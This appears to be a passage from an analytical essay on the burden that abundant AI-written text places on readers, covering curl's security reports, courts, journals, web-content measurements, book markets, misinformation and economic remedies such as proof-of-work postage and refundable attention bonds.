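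Poor reports used to be easy to recognise, but LLMs changed that. In December 2023, a user reported a flaw in clear English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the relevant code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, and closed the report only after questioning the reporter until the afternoon. In May 2025, another report described an attack through a function that did not exist in curl and included made-up output from a debugging tool. In the conference talk that Brockmeier's article covers, Stenberg said that he had wasted far too much time on it.

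By September 2025, the curl project was receiving three or four security reports a week. Stenberg (2025) explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven people on the security team. That year, the share of reports the team confirmed fell below 5 per cent. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove the reward for reporting invented flaws.

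It is hard to say how much this achieved. Far fewer reports arrived in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many projects, to GitHub. Money can't have been the only cause of the flood, because HackerOne's data showed no similar rise in reports at other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails.

### When the reports became accurate

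Curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without a bounty. Reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but Stenberg (2026) found in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16 per cent of them now described real vulnerabilities. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

Better models probably explain most of this improvement. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that LLMs found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one standard test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

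A rough calculation shows why curl's maintainers were worse off even though the reports had improved. Suppose each report takes four hours to assess. At 3.5 reports a week, with 5 per cent valid, the team spends 14 hours a week on assessment and 80 hours for each vulnerability it confirms. At seven reports a week, with 15 per cent valid, the time per confirmed vulnerability falls by two-thirds to about 27 hours, but the weekly total doubles to 28 hours.

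The real increase was probably larger, because good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Maintainers can stop once they recognise that a flaw is invented, but if it is real they also have to fix it, work out when it entered the code, and publish an advisory for users. In spring 2026, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

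In October, Stenberg (2026) reported in *ignore the slop* that invented flaws had been "practically gone" since spring. He no longer called the reports slop because they were typically accurate, but they were hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive. Every one of the hundreds he had received in recent months showed signs of AI use. He wrote that in a good report, a person explains the problem briefly in the first paragraph and attaches the rest. Later that week, Stenberg (2026) described in *Daniel's week* a stretch of days with about ten new reports each. At four hours per report, ten a day would occupy five people full-time.

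AI makes it easier for a maintainer to check whether a reported flaw exists, because reports now often include code that the maintainer can run to trigger it. Such code used to be difficult for reporters to write. The maintainer still has to decide whether the flaw could harm anybody.

An experiment in November shows how much work that decision can involve. Curl asked Anthropic to examine its code with OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. On 5 November, the maintainers received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

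| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings, or 91 per cent, pointed to something that needed fixing. The maintainers considered only 11 per cent to be vulnerabilities, partly because they had recently raised their threshold. Most of the bugs were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. Thirteen days after the email, 11 were still waiting for a fix, and nobody had looked at another 23 findings that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs.

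Stack Overflow's moderators objected to answers that looked good but were wrong. Text that is mostly right has also overloaded its readers at curl. So more accurate models won't remove the burden by themselves, and they can add to it if they find real problems faster than people can deal with them.

### How curl has tried to limit the work

The curl project first tried to discourage careless reporters. When it added a question about AI use to its reporting form, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, but bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day.

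Many people suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg decided against it in January 2026, because international payments and refund disputes would create more work and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule it out for the future.

For pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, curl has a filter that takes less of its maintainers' time. About 200 automatic checks run on each one, and maintainers don't need to look at it until it passes. By October, however, contributors were submitting many more AI-assisted changes with long generated explanations, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand their own proposals. The project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, with or without AI. A careful contributor can still submit many changes over a year, but has to finish some before starting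 others.

Since 26 October, curl has also required people to report minor vulnerabilities in public. It used to handle every report in private so that attackers would not learn of a flaw before users had the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers now have slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw. In return, outsiders can help assess reports and write fixes, so more people can share the work, although each report takes as much work as before. Curl still handles the most serious flaws in private, but these are rare. Maintainers could quickly judge over 90 per cent of recent submissions to be less serious.

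Curl can't dismiss reports of minor flaws. Software projects give each confirmed vulnerability a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and a reporter can appeal if curl turns them down. If the flaw is real, someone else will assign the number.

The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026. They rested, returned to neglected work and heard no complaints. Stenberg said it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. This suggests that their duty to respond is less strict than a judge's. No law requires them to fix anything, though some sell support contracts and all care about curl's reputation. The lack of known attacks during July is only weak evidence that the pause was safe, because an attacker who found a flaw would have had good reason to keep quiet.

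### What the fixes are worth

By mid-November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg, nearly as many as in almost seven years of paying bounties. Most were minor, but one was among the worst in curl for a long time. Under rare conditions, it allowed a malicious server to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. An Anthropic employee found it with OSS Scanner, and the maintainers moved up curl's October release to fix it. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely because an attempt would more likely crash the program. But criminals can use the same AI tools, so finding such flaws before they do is valuable.

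The reports' benefit to users could easily exceed the cost of handling them. If the team spent 28 hours a week on reports for 46 weeks, at $100 an hour, the total would be about $130,000, or a tiny fraction of a cent for each of curl's thirty billion installations. But a handful of maintainers do the work, and most of the companies that use curl pay them nothing. When the project offered continued support to paying customers during the July pause, no new company signed up. Because the reports are worth having, much of curl's problem is who pays for reading them.

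### Thousands of findings and few fixes

Anthropic has been searching other open-source software for flaws on a much larger scale through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Its public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report had 7,349 entries at that date. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Most of the other entries were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

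Anthropic (2026) reports on its dashboard that 629 of 5,087 reported findings had been fixed, or about 12 per cent, whereas VulnCheck's count puts the share at about 4 per cent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in these figures.

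Both percentages understate what maintainers will eventually fix, because fixes take time and Anthropic added 63 per cent of the ledger's entries in the last two months. However, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in that period, although the ledger already had more than 2,700 entries when it began.

Checking findings before they reach maintainers is also a bottleneck. Anthropic pays outside security firms to do this, and they had reviewed only 6,376 findings, or about one in six. They judged 94 per cent of these to be real. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything, and left them to verify the findings themselves.

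Reviewing AI-generated findings can cost far more than producing them. A slide in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The estimate assumes that a person reviews every finding. The application's owner could avoid that by starting with the most serious ones, but only if the severity ratings are reliable. According to an analysis cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

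KIberblick's founder runs a much smaller AI scanning service that checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings across 15 projects. He is promoting his own service, and those projects may not be typical, but the result is what one would expect when senders do more of the checking. His service also reports far fewer flaws.

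### Journal editors and referees

A referee can decline to review a paper, but the journal's editor still has to give every author a decision. Editors who reject weak AI-written papers themselves, as those at Organization Science do, spare their referees the work but have more to read. If a journal received 1,000 papers a year and its editors spent half an hour on each first decision, a 42 per cent rise in submissions, like the one at Organization Science, would add 210 hours of work a year.

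Editors also have to work harder to find referees. At the invitation acceptance rates Achim cites, an editor seeking two reports on a paper had to send about five invitations in 2018 and about nine in 2024. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason, but the additional papers reached journals when referees were already scarce. Some conferences now limit how many papers each author may submit. Some referees also use AI to write their reports, which gives editors another text to check.

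Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen, "but the underlying argument isn't quite there". This is one editor's experience, but it points to a difference between checking arguments and checking software. A curl maintainer can often run the attached code to see whether a flaw exists, while an editor can find the gap in a bioethics argument only by following the reasoning.

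### Comments and records requests

Narayanan says AI makes it easier to write public comments on proposed regulations, testimony for hearings and challenges to tax authorities. How much this burdens an agency depends on what the law requires it to do with each text.

American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule and respond to the significant points, but they don't have to count the comments as votes. If 20,000 people make the same argument, one answer is enough, as long as the staff can tell that it is the same argument.

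The best-known flood of comments came in 2017, before ChatGPT, when the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with automated software. A program can easily group copies of the same text, but LLMs can word each comment differently and give it a personal story. Staff would then need software that groups comments by meaning, and would have to make sure it didn't discard a comment that made a new point.

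Requests for government records are harder to group, because each may need its own search. American federal law normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide on a request. Suppose a request takes a minute to write with AI, and an official needs ten hours to find the records and remove private information. Someone could then write 60 requests in an hour and create 600 hours of work. As at curl, the requests may all be legitimate and clearly written.

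### People who sue without a lawyer

The best figures on official institutions come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases that did not involve prisoners. People without a lawyer filed about 11 per cent of these cases for many years, but 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people representing themselves filed an average of about 23,000 suits a year between 2005 and 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025.

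The 18,500 additional suits equal about 6 per cent of the roughly 300,000 civil suits that federal district courts receive each year, so the number of cases alone would not overwhelm the courts. But each case also seems to involve more work. FindLaw reports 158 per cent more entries in the court records of these cases than before AI. If that figure compares total entries across all the cases, the average case has about 43 per cent more entries, because the number of cases rose by 80 per cent. Judges have to rule on the extra motions, and the people being sued have to pay someone to answer them.

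AI may not have caused the whole increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes that consumer debts and defaults have also risen, and that more people represented themselves after the 2008 financial crisis. But that earlier rise was about 13 per cent in six years, compared with 52 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Shah and Levy also found the recent increase in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, but not in more complex ones. This fits with AI being a cause, although debt disputes often involve formulaic documents too.

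Tests for AI-written text don't account for all of the increase. FindLaw reports that 18 per cent of a sample of complaints from 2026 tested positive. If the same share applied in 2025, AI would have helped write about 7,500 of that year's 41,490 suits, less than half of the increase. The tests may miss edited text, and some plaintiffs may ask a chatbot how to sue but write the complaint themselves.

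Courts also have to deal with invented citations. In a 2023 New York case, two lawyers submitted a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Checking that a decision exists takes little time, but somebody has to do it for every citation. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check, and a judge who misses an invented citation could base a ruling on it.

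### Who gains from easier writing

AI also helps people with something important to report or a right to defend. Stenberg does not object to reporters using it to write in English, since people who struggle with the language can still find real flaws. Without AI, some people might not file a complaint in court at all. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI caused the increase, and that their figures might instead show that AI is helping people reach court without a lawyer. FindLaw likewise suggests that many people would once have given up on their claims, whether or not they had merit.

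*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined about 2.8 million filings and found no evidence that people representing themselves now win more often. Courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI, and those cases ended at an earlier stage. AI may not be the reason, since people with weak claims may be more likely to use it after lawyers have turned them down. But if poor writing had been the main obstacle to good claims, the success rate would probably have risen.

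More people can win even when the success rate is low. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, plaintiffs without a lawyer lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017. If 4 per cent of the 18,500 additional plaintiffs won, 740 people a year would succeed who might otherwise not have sued, and courts and defendants would have to handle about 17,800 unsuccessful cases. The number of winners would be lower if the new claims are weaker than the old ones, and higher if settlements count as wins. Whether the benefit to the winners justifies the extra work depends on what the 740 had lost and how quickly a judge can recognise the other cases as hopeless.

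## The open web: how much AI text there is, and its effect on quality

Premise 4, that unchecked text misleads readers or crowds out better text, is harder to establish for the open web than for curl or the courts, because a web reader can close a useless page within seconds, while a court has to rule even on a hopeless complaint. Even a huge amount of AI text would do little harm if hardly anyone read it, or if it were as accurate as what people wrote before.

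### How much AI text is there?

The marketing agency Graphite reported in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025) that new articles written mainly by AI had briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024. Its detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of older articles as AI-written. In a 2026 follow-up, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles. It found that 49.9 per cent of those from the first quarter of 2026 were written mainly by AI, a share that had hardly changed in a year. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from the European police agency Europol had estimated that 90 per cent of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

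Graphite counts only new articles, but much of the web is older or consists of other kinds of page. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web. In July 2026, 10 per cent of pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. The share was 35 per cent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although Pew found dates on only 10 to 15 per cent of pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found a share of about 35 per cent among websites that were new in mid-2025.

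The largest study gives a higher figure for the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested 5.1 million pages in many languages. They estimate that by August 2026, 24 per cent of pages with at least 500 characters contained some text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

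These figures are corrected for detector errors. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of AI pages, wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, and flags 20 per cent of all pages. The true share of AI pages is then (20 − 5)/(70 − 5), or about 23 per cent. The correction matters because detectors make more mistakes on real webpages than on test texts. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1 per cent of human test texts, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022.

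Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 33 per cent, over three times Pew's 10 per cent, although both used the same web archive and the same main detector. Correcting for detector errors does not explain the gap. If Pew's detector missed 28 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human ones, the correction would raise its figure only to about 13 per cent. Pew may have used a stricter setting, since it flagged fewer pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the AI share of existing English pages is uncertain by a factor of about three.

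Graphite's plateau and the acceleration Visokay and colleagues found can both be real. If AI writes half of all new pages, its share of existing pages keeps rising toward half. But a constant share of new pages would not normally make that rise speed up, so AI is probably still spreading on pages Graphite does not count, such as shop and local business sites.

Newspapers use less AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of AI in 9.1 per cent of 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025. The share was 1.7 per cent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

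In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied their own detector to about 2.4 million social media posts. It flagged 37 per cent of Medium posts and 39 per cent of Quora posts from October 2024, but only 2.5 per cent of Reddit posts from that month. It also flagged 1 to 2 per cent of posts on each site from January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, presumably by mistake.

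| Study | Share with AI text | Human texts wrongly flagged | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 50% of new English articles, early 2026 (mainly AI) | 1.4 to 1.8% | Marketing agency; detector companies provided access |
| Dolezal and colleagues | 35% of new English websites, mid-2025 | None in their tests of texts over 50 words | Universities and the Internet Archive; grant from Pangram, the detector's maker |
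| Bestvater and colleagues | 10% of existing English pages, July 2026 | About 1% | Pew Research Center, funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% of existing pages, August 2026 | 4.5% of English-only pages, before correction | Researchers at a University of Washington summer institute |
| Russell and colleagues | 9% of US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 0.001 to 0.08% in earlier tests | National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy; some authors work at Pangram |

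All five studies relied at least partly on detectors from Pangram, so they may share its errors. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram's commercial detector on passages of about 500 words. The detector flagged none of the 495 human passages and caught all 297 that AI had written from a short prompt. But it missed 10 per cent of the passages in which AI imitated a particular author, and 25 per cent when that author was a scientist. The studies' estimates therefore probably leave out some of the most carefully disguised AI text.

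### What people see

AI articles seem to be underrepresented among top search results. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, Graphite found that people had written 86 per cent of the top results on Google and 82 per cent of the articles that chatbots cited. Age may explain part of the difference, because search results include old pages that have had years to attract links. A high rank doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) collected ten leading Google results for each of 1,000 questions, and an AI judge rated only 52 per cent of these pages correct.

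Visokay and colleagues also found less AI text on prominent sites. They ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent in the bottom group of small-business and personal sites. PageRank also roughly estimates how much time someone following links at random would spend on each site. Weighting their figures by PageRank implies that 15 to 21 per cent of the pages such a person saw would contain AI text, compared with 24 per cent of all pages. However, most people reach pages through search engines and feeds, so this is a poor guide to what they read.

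Feeds can favour AI content because they promote whatever holds people's attention. Weedon and colleagues give the example of "Shrimp Jesus", a series of AI images that spread widely on Facebook in 2024. Spam networks created many of the posts to attract an audience, which they later sent to scam sites or pages full of ads. It is unclear whether AI text does equally well in feeds.

Search engines also put their own AI text above the results. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) found that about six in ten people had visited a search page with an AI summary in one month of browsing data. Someone who clicks only on human-written pages may therefore still read AI text regularly.

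### Has online text become less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues had a language model select up to five factual claims from each website in their sample, and 50 people then looked for evidence for or against them. The share of claims found to be false did not rise in months when more of the new websites used AI. The researchers also found no significant change in writing style, repetitiveness or the number of links to other sites.

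In the study, AI websites were on average 33 per cent more similar in meaning to one another than human-written ones, and they scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Months with more AI text had less variety overall and a more cheerful tone.

The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks because the study, with only 33 monthly samples, could easily have missed a moderate difference between AI and human pages. If 5 per cent of claims on human pages and 8 per cent on AI pages were false, raising the AI share from zero to 35 per cent would increase the overall error rate only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

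Comparing individual articles shows a much larger difference. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 newspaper articles the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found made-up claims, such as invented quotes or incorrect statistics, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. The samples are small, and AI may not explain the whole gap, because the small papers that use it most may also have fewer editors to check articles. Newer models may also produce fewer made-up claims than those of 2025.

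Only 5.2 per cent of the articles in the newspaper sample were fully AI-generated. If the error rates hold for all of them, the share of newspaper articles with a made-up claim would rise from 5 to about 7 per cent. This small increase is compatible with what Dolezal and colleagues found for the web, but it is unevenly spread. Premise 4 holds for a reader whose local paper switched entirely to AI, because that reader could find a made-up claim in two out of every five articles and would seldom know that AI had written them.

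### More books and a lower average

A falling average does not necessarily leave readers worse off, because few people choose what to read at random. Suppose a bookshop gets ten new crime novels a month. On a scale from 0 to 10, one deserves an 8, three a 6 and six a 4. With AI, the shop gets 20 more, of which one deserves a 9, one a 7 and the other 18 a 2. The result depends on how a reader chooses:

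| How the reader chooses | Average quality before | Average quality after |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one book at random | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Samples three at random and finishes the best | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Follows a reliable guide to the best book | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The best book is better than before, but only readers with a reliable guide benefit. Most of the additional books are bad, so sampling three is no longer enough.

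NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* shows monthly e-book releases on Amazon growing from about 120,000 in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied a sample of 333,000 e-books from 2020 to 2025, measuring quality mainly by how many people had rated a book. Average quality fell as releases increased. In each category, the 100 most popular new books each month were no better than before, but the next thousand were better, so the additional titles improved the choice below the bestsellers.

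The number of ratings is a questionable measure of quality, though. If three times as many books compete for the same readers, ratings per book fall by two-thirds even if every book is as good as before. In the latest version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel replaced "quality" with "usage" in the title. They still report that average star ratings fell, which greater competition doesn't explain. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. These books had fewer readers, mostly because of who chose to use AI.

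Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of the benefit to readers has shrunk with each revision. In January 2026, they calculated that LLMs could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. They later put the gain from AI books at 7 per cent for 2025, and in the latest version they describe it only as modest. They also leave open how much time readers spend searching.

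Researchers disagree about whether AI books crowd out others. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before LLMs now publish more books in total, and as many without AI as before. Peter Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes another study that found AI books taking revenue and top sales ranks through sheer numbers. Both findings could be right, since authors may keep writing for some time after their income falls. If they eventually stopped, that would fit Akerlof's account of good sellers leaving a market. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI crowded out other work in a market for images, but that the quality and variety of the images people bought increased.

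### Does demand limit the damage?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated because the supply of misinformation already exceeded demand. A small minority of people do most of the reading of false stories, often because the stories support views they already hold, and they had plenty to choose from before ChatGPT. Better-written falsehoods would add little, since crude ones already satisfy these readers. Tailoring a false story to one person also doesn't ensure that the person will see it.

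Earlier research supports the view that publishing more unreliable articles does not necessarily lead people to read more of them. Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet. Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election. Suppose someone reads 100 items a day, one of them from an unreliable site. If AI multiplies the number of unreliable articles by ten, she still reads 100 items. She will see more unreliable ones only if a search engine, a feed or a friend shows her more of them.

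Later evidence from elections is mostly consistent with this. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intention to deceive in half of the cases they examined from that year's elections around the world. The deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. But most of the cases involved images, audio or video, so they are weaker evidence about text.

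The argument is weaker where AI text reaches people through a source they already use. People can come across a false story in their local newspaper without looking for one, and loyal readers are more exposed to the paper's errors because they keep reading it. Simon and colleagues wrote mainly about misinformation and the people who seek it out, whereas the invented quotes that Russell and colleagues found were probably mistakes by newsrooms trying to save time.

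AI could also influence distribution by running accounts that like and share content until it looks popular. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) call this "synthetic consensus" in *Industrialized Deception*. If it worked on a large scale, demand and distribution would no longer be independent limits on supply. They describe the danger but do not measure how much such accounts increase the content's reach.

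Propagandists can benefit from AI even without such accounts. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked website that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as before. The study shows that AI made production easier, but it doesn't show that the site gained readers. Running AI detection and fact-checks on the pages in people's browsing records would better test whether they now see more false text.

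### When people doubt true material

AI text could also do harm by leading people to dismiss true material as fake, even if no one believes a falsehood. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that when convincing fakes are common and checking takes a lot of effort, people may reasonably discount all digital evidence. Honest people then have to work harder to prove what they say, and dishonest people can deny real evidence more easily.

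Readers could lose more by becoming more suspicious than by believing fakes, as Acerbi, Altay and Mercier pointed out in 2022. Suppose 95 of every 100 items a person reads are true, and she believes all 100. If she starts rejecting a fifth of what she reads, without getting better at telling true from false, she rejects one false item and 19 true ones.

Several experiments show that people can be led to doubt true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain news headlines, some of them labelled as AI-generated. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Its effect was a third as large as that of the label "false". *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, tested how over 15,000 Americans reacted when politicians falsely dismissed real scandals as misinformation. The politicians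 gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video. Their denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

Many people worry about AI's effect on the internet, but surveys show no collapse in trust in news. Most of the American adults surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues believed that AI was making the internet less accurate, although the researchers' own tests found no such effect. People who seldom used AI were more likely to believe it was harmful. In the Reuters Institute's yearly surveys of dozens of countries, about 40 per cent of people said they trusted most news most of the time in each year from 2023 to 2025. Because the surveys cover news in general, they could miss growing doubt about unfamiliar websites or individual writers.

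Such doubt can seriously harm an individual writer. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review days after announcing the award, because a journalist had reported that an AI detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the dispute was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case that month.

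## Charging writers and limiting submissions

A manager who sends an 8.4-minute report to 100 colleagues uses up $420 of their time and pays nothing. If he had to pay even part of that sum, he would have a reason to shorten the report, check it or send it to fewer people. Economists call a charge equal to the harm an act does to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Senders could pay the charge in money, use computer time instead, or put down a deposit that they lose if they waste the reader's time. A quota has a similar effect, because each submission uses up part of a limited allowance.

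### Paying in computer time

The idea of making email senders use computer time came from Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, after one of the two computer scientists returned from a short holiday to 241 emails. They chose computer time over a fee because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp. In their proposal, the sender's computer solves a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's mail program checks the solution before delivering the message.

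The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check, and solving thousands of puzzles must not make each one easier. One of Dwork and Naor's examples uses a large prime number, *p*. The mail program turns the message, the recipient's address and the time into a number, *x*. The sender's computer must then find a number whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. If *p* is about 300 digits long, this takes roughly a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one. Recipients could exempt people they often heard from, and senders of legitimate bulk mail could pay a fee instead.

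Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, uses a simpler puzzle. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number, and turns them into a string of bits that looks random. It keeps changing the arbitrary number until the string starts with enough zeros. Getting twenty zeros takes about a million attempts on average, and each further zero doubles the work. The recipient's computer can check the result in one attempt.

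Postage of this kind is useful only if it stops spammers without stopping ordinary senders. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how long each puzzle would have to take to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers might pay up to 0.1 cents per message, so each computer would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in that $2. To prevent that, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

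Spammers would buy fast computers, while other people would use the ones they had. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor had designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does. Even with these puzzles, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest. Someone with a slow computer could therefore send only about 500 messages a day, roughly eight times the 60 or so ordinary messages that the average computer sent.

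Many spammers also used other people's computers, as the operators of Storm later did, and paid nothing for the processing. Laurie and Clayton calculated that if spammers controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1 per cent of the volume of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took nearly six minutes to solve for each message. An honest sender could then send 250 messages a day, four times the average. Records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider showed that a limit of four times the average would have stopped 1.56 per cent of them on a typical day, and a limit of eight times the average would have stopped 0.62 per cent. Counted by the hour, the share was between 5 and 13 per cent, because many people send their email soon after switching on their computer.

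According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. Camp and Liu proposed combining postage with a record of each computer's past behaviour, but such a record helps a filter even without postage.

Postage also works badly against AI text sent to one person. If computer time costs $1 a day, postage of 43 seconds comes to 0.05 cents per message. Sending a million advertisements would then cost $500, far more than the $7.80 per million that Storm's pharmacy messages earned. But the parent who emailed the tutor would have paid only 0.05 cents to take up more than ten minutes of the tutor's time.

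### A deposit the reader can keep

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed that strangers put down a deposit, which they called an attention bond. The recipient sets the amount, reads the message, and then either returns the money or keeps it. Senders know what their message contains and can decide whether to risk the money, whereas a filter has to estimate the message's value from its wording.

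Suppose reading a message takes ten minutes, worth $5, and a sender gains $2 whenever a stranger reads one. A careful sender wastes the reader's time with one message in ten, and a careless sender with nine in ten. If the recipient keeps the deposit only when the message was a waste of time, the average gain or loss per message is:

| Charge | Careful sender | Careless sender |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |
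| Fee of $1 | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Fee of $5 | −$3.00 | −$3.00 |
| Refundable deposit of $5 | +$1.50 | −$2.50 |

A fee stops both senders or neither, because both gain the same amount and pay the same fee. The deposit stops only the careless sender, and any deposit between $2.22 and $20 would do the same. The deposit works even if AI makes writing free, and it does not require anyone to detect AI. The engineer who checked her AI-drafted note on the pump failure would get her money back.

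A deposit can be better than a filter that never makes mistakes. Suppose a message is worth $8 to the sender but wastes ten minutes of the reader's time, worth $5. A perfect filter would block it. With a $5 deposit that the reader keeps, the sender is still $3 better off and the reader is paid for the lost time.

Recipients can abuse this system because they make money by keeping deposits. If a recipient also keeps the deposits on a third of the good messages, the careful sender loses four deposits in ten, or $2 per message, and has nothing to gain by writing. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may misrepresent what they want to take more from senders. A recipient has a reason to be fair only if she hopes to hear from good senders again.

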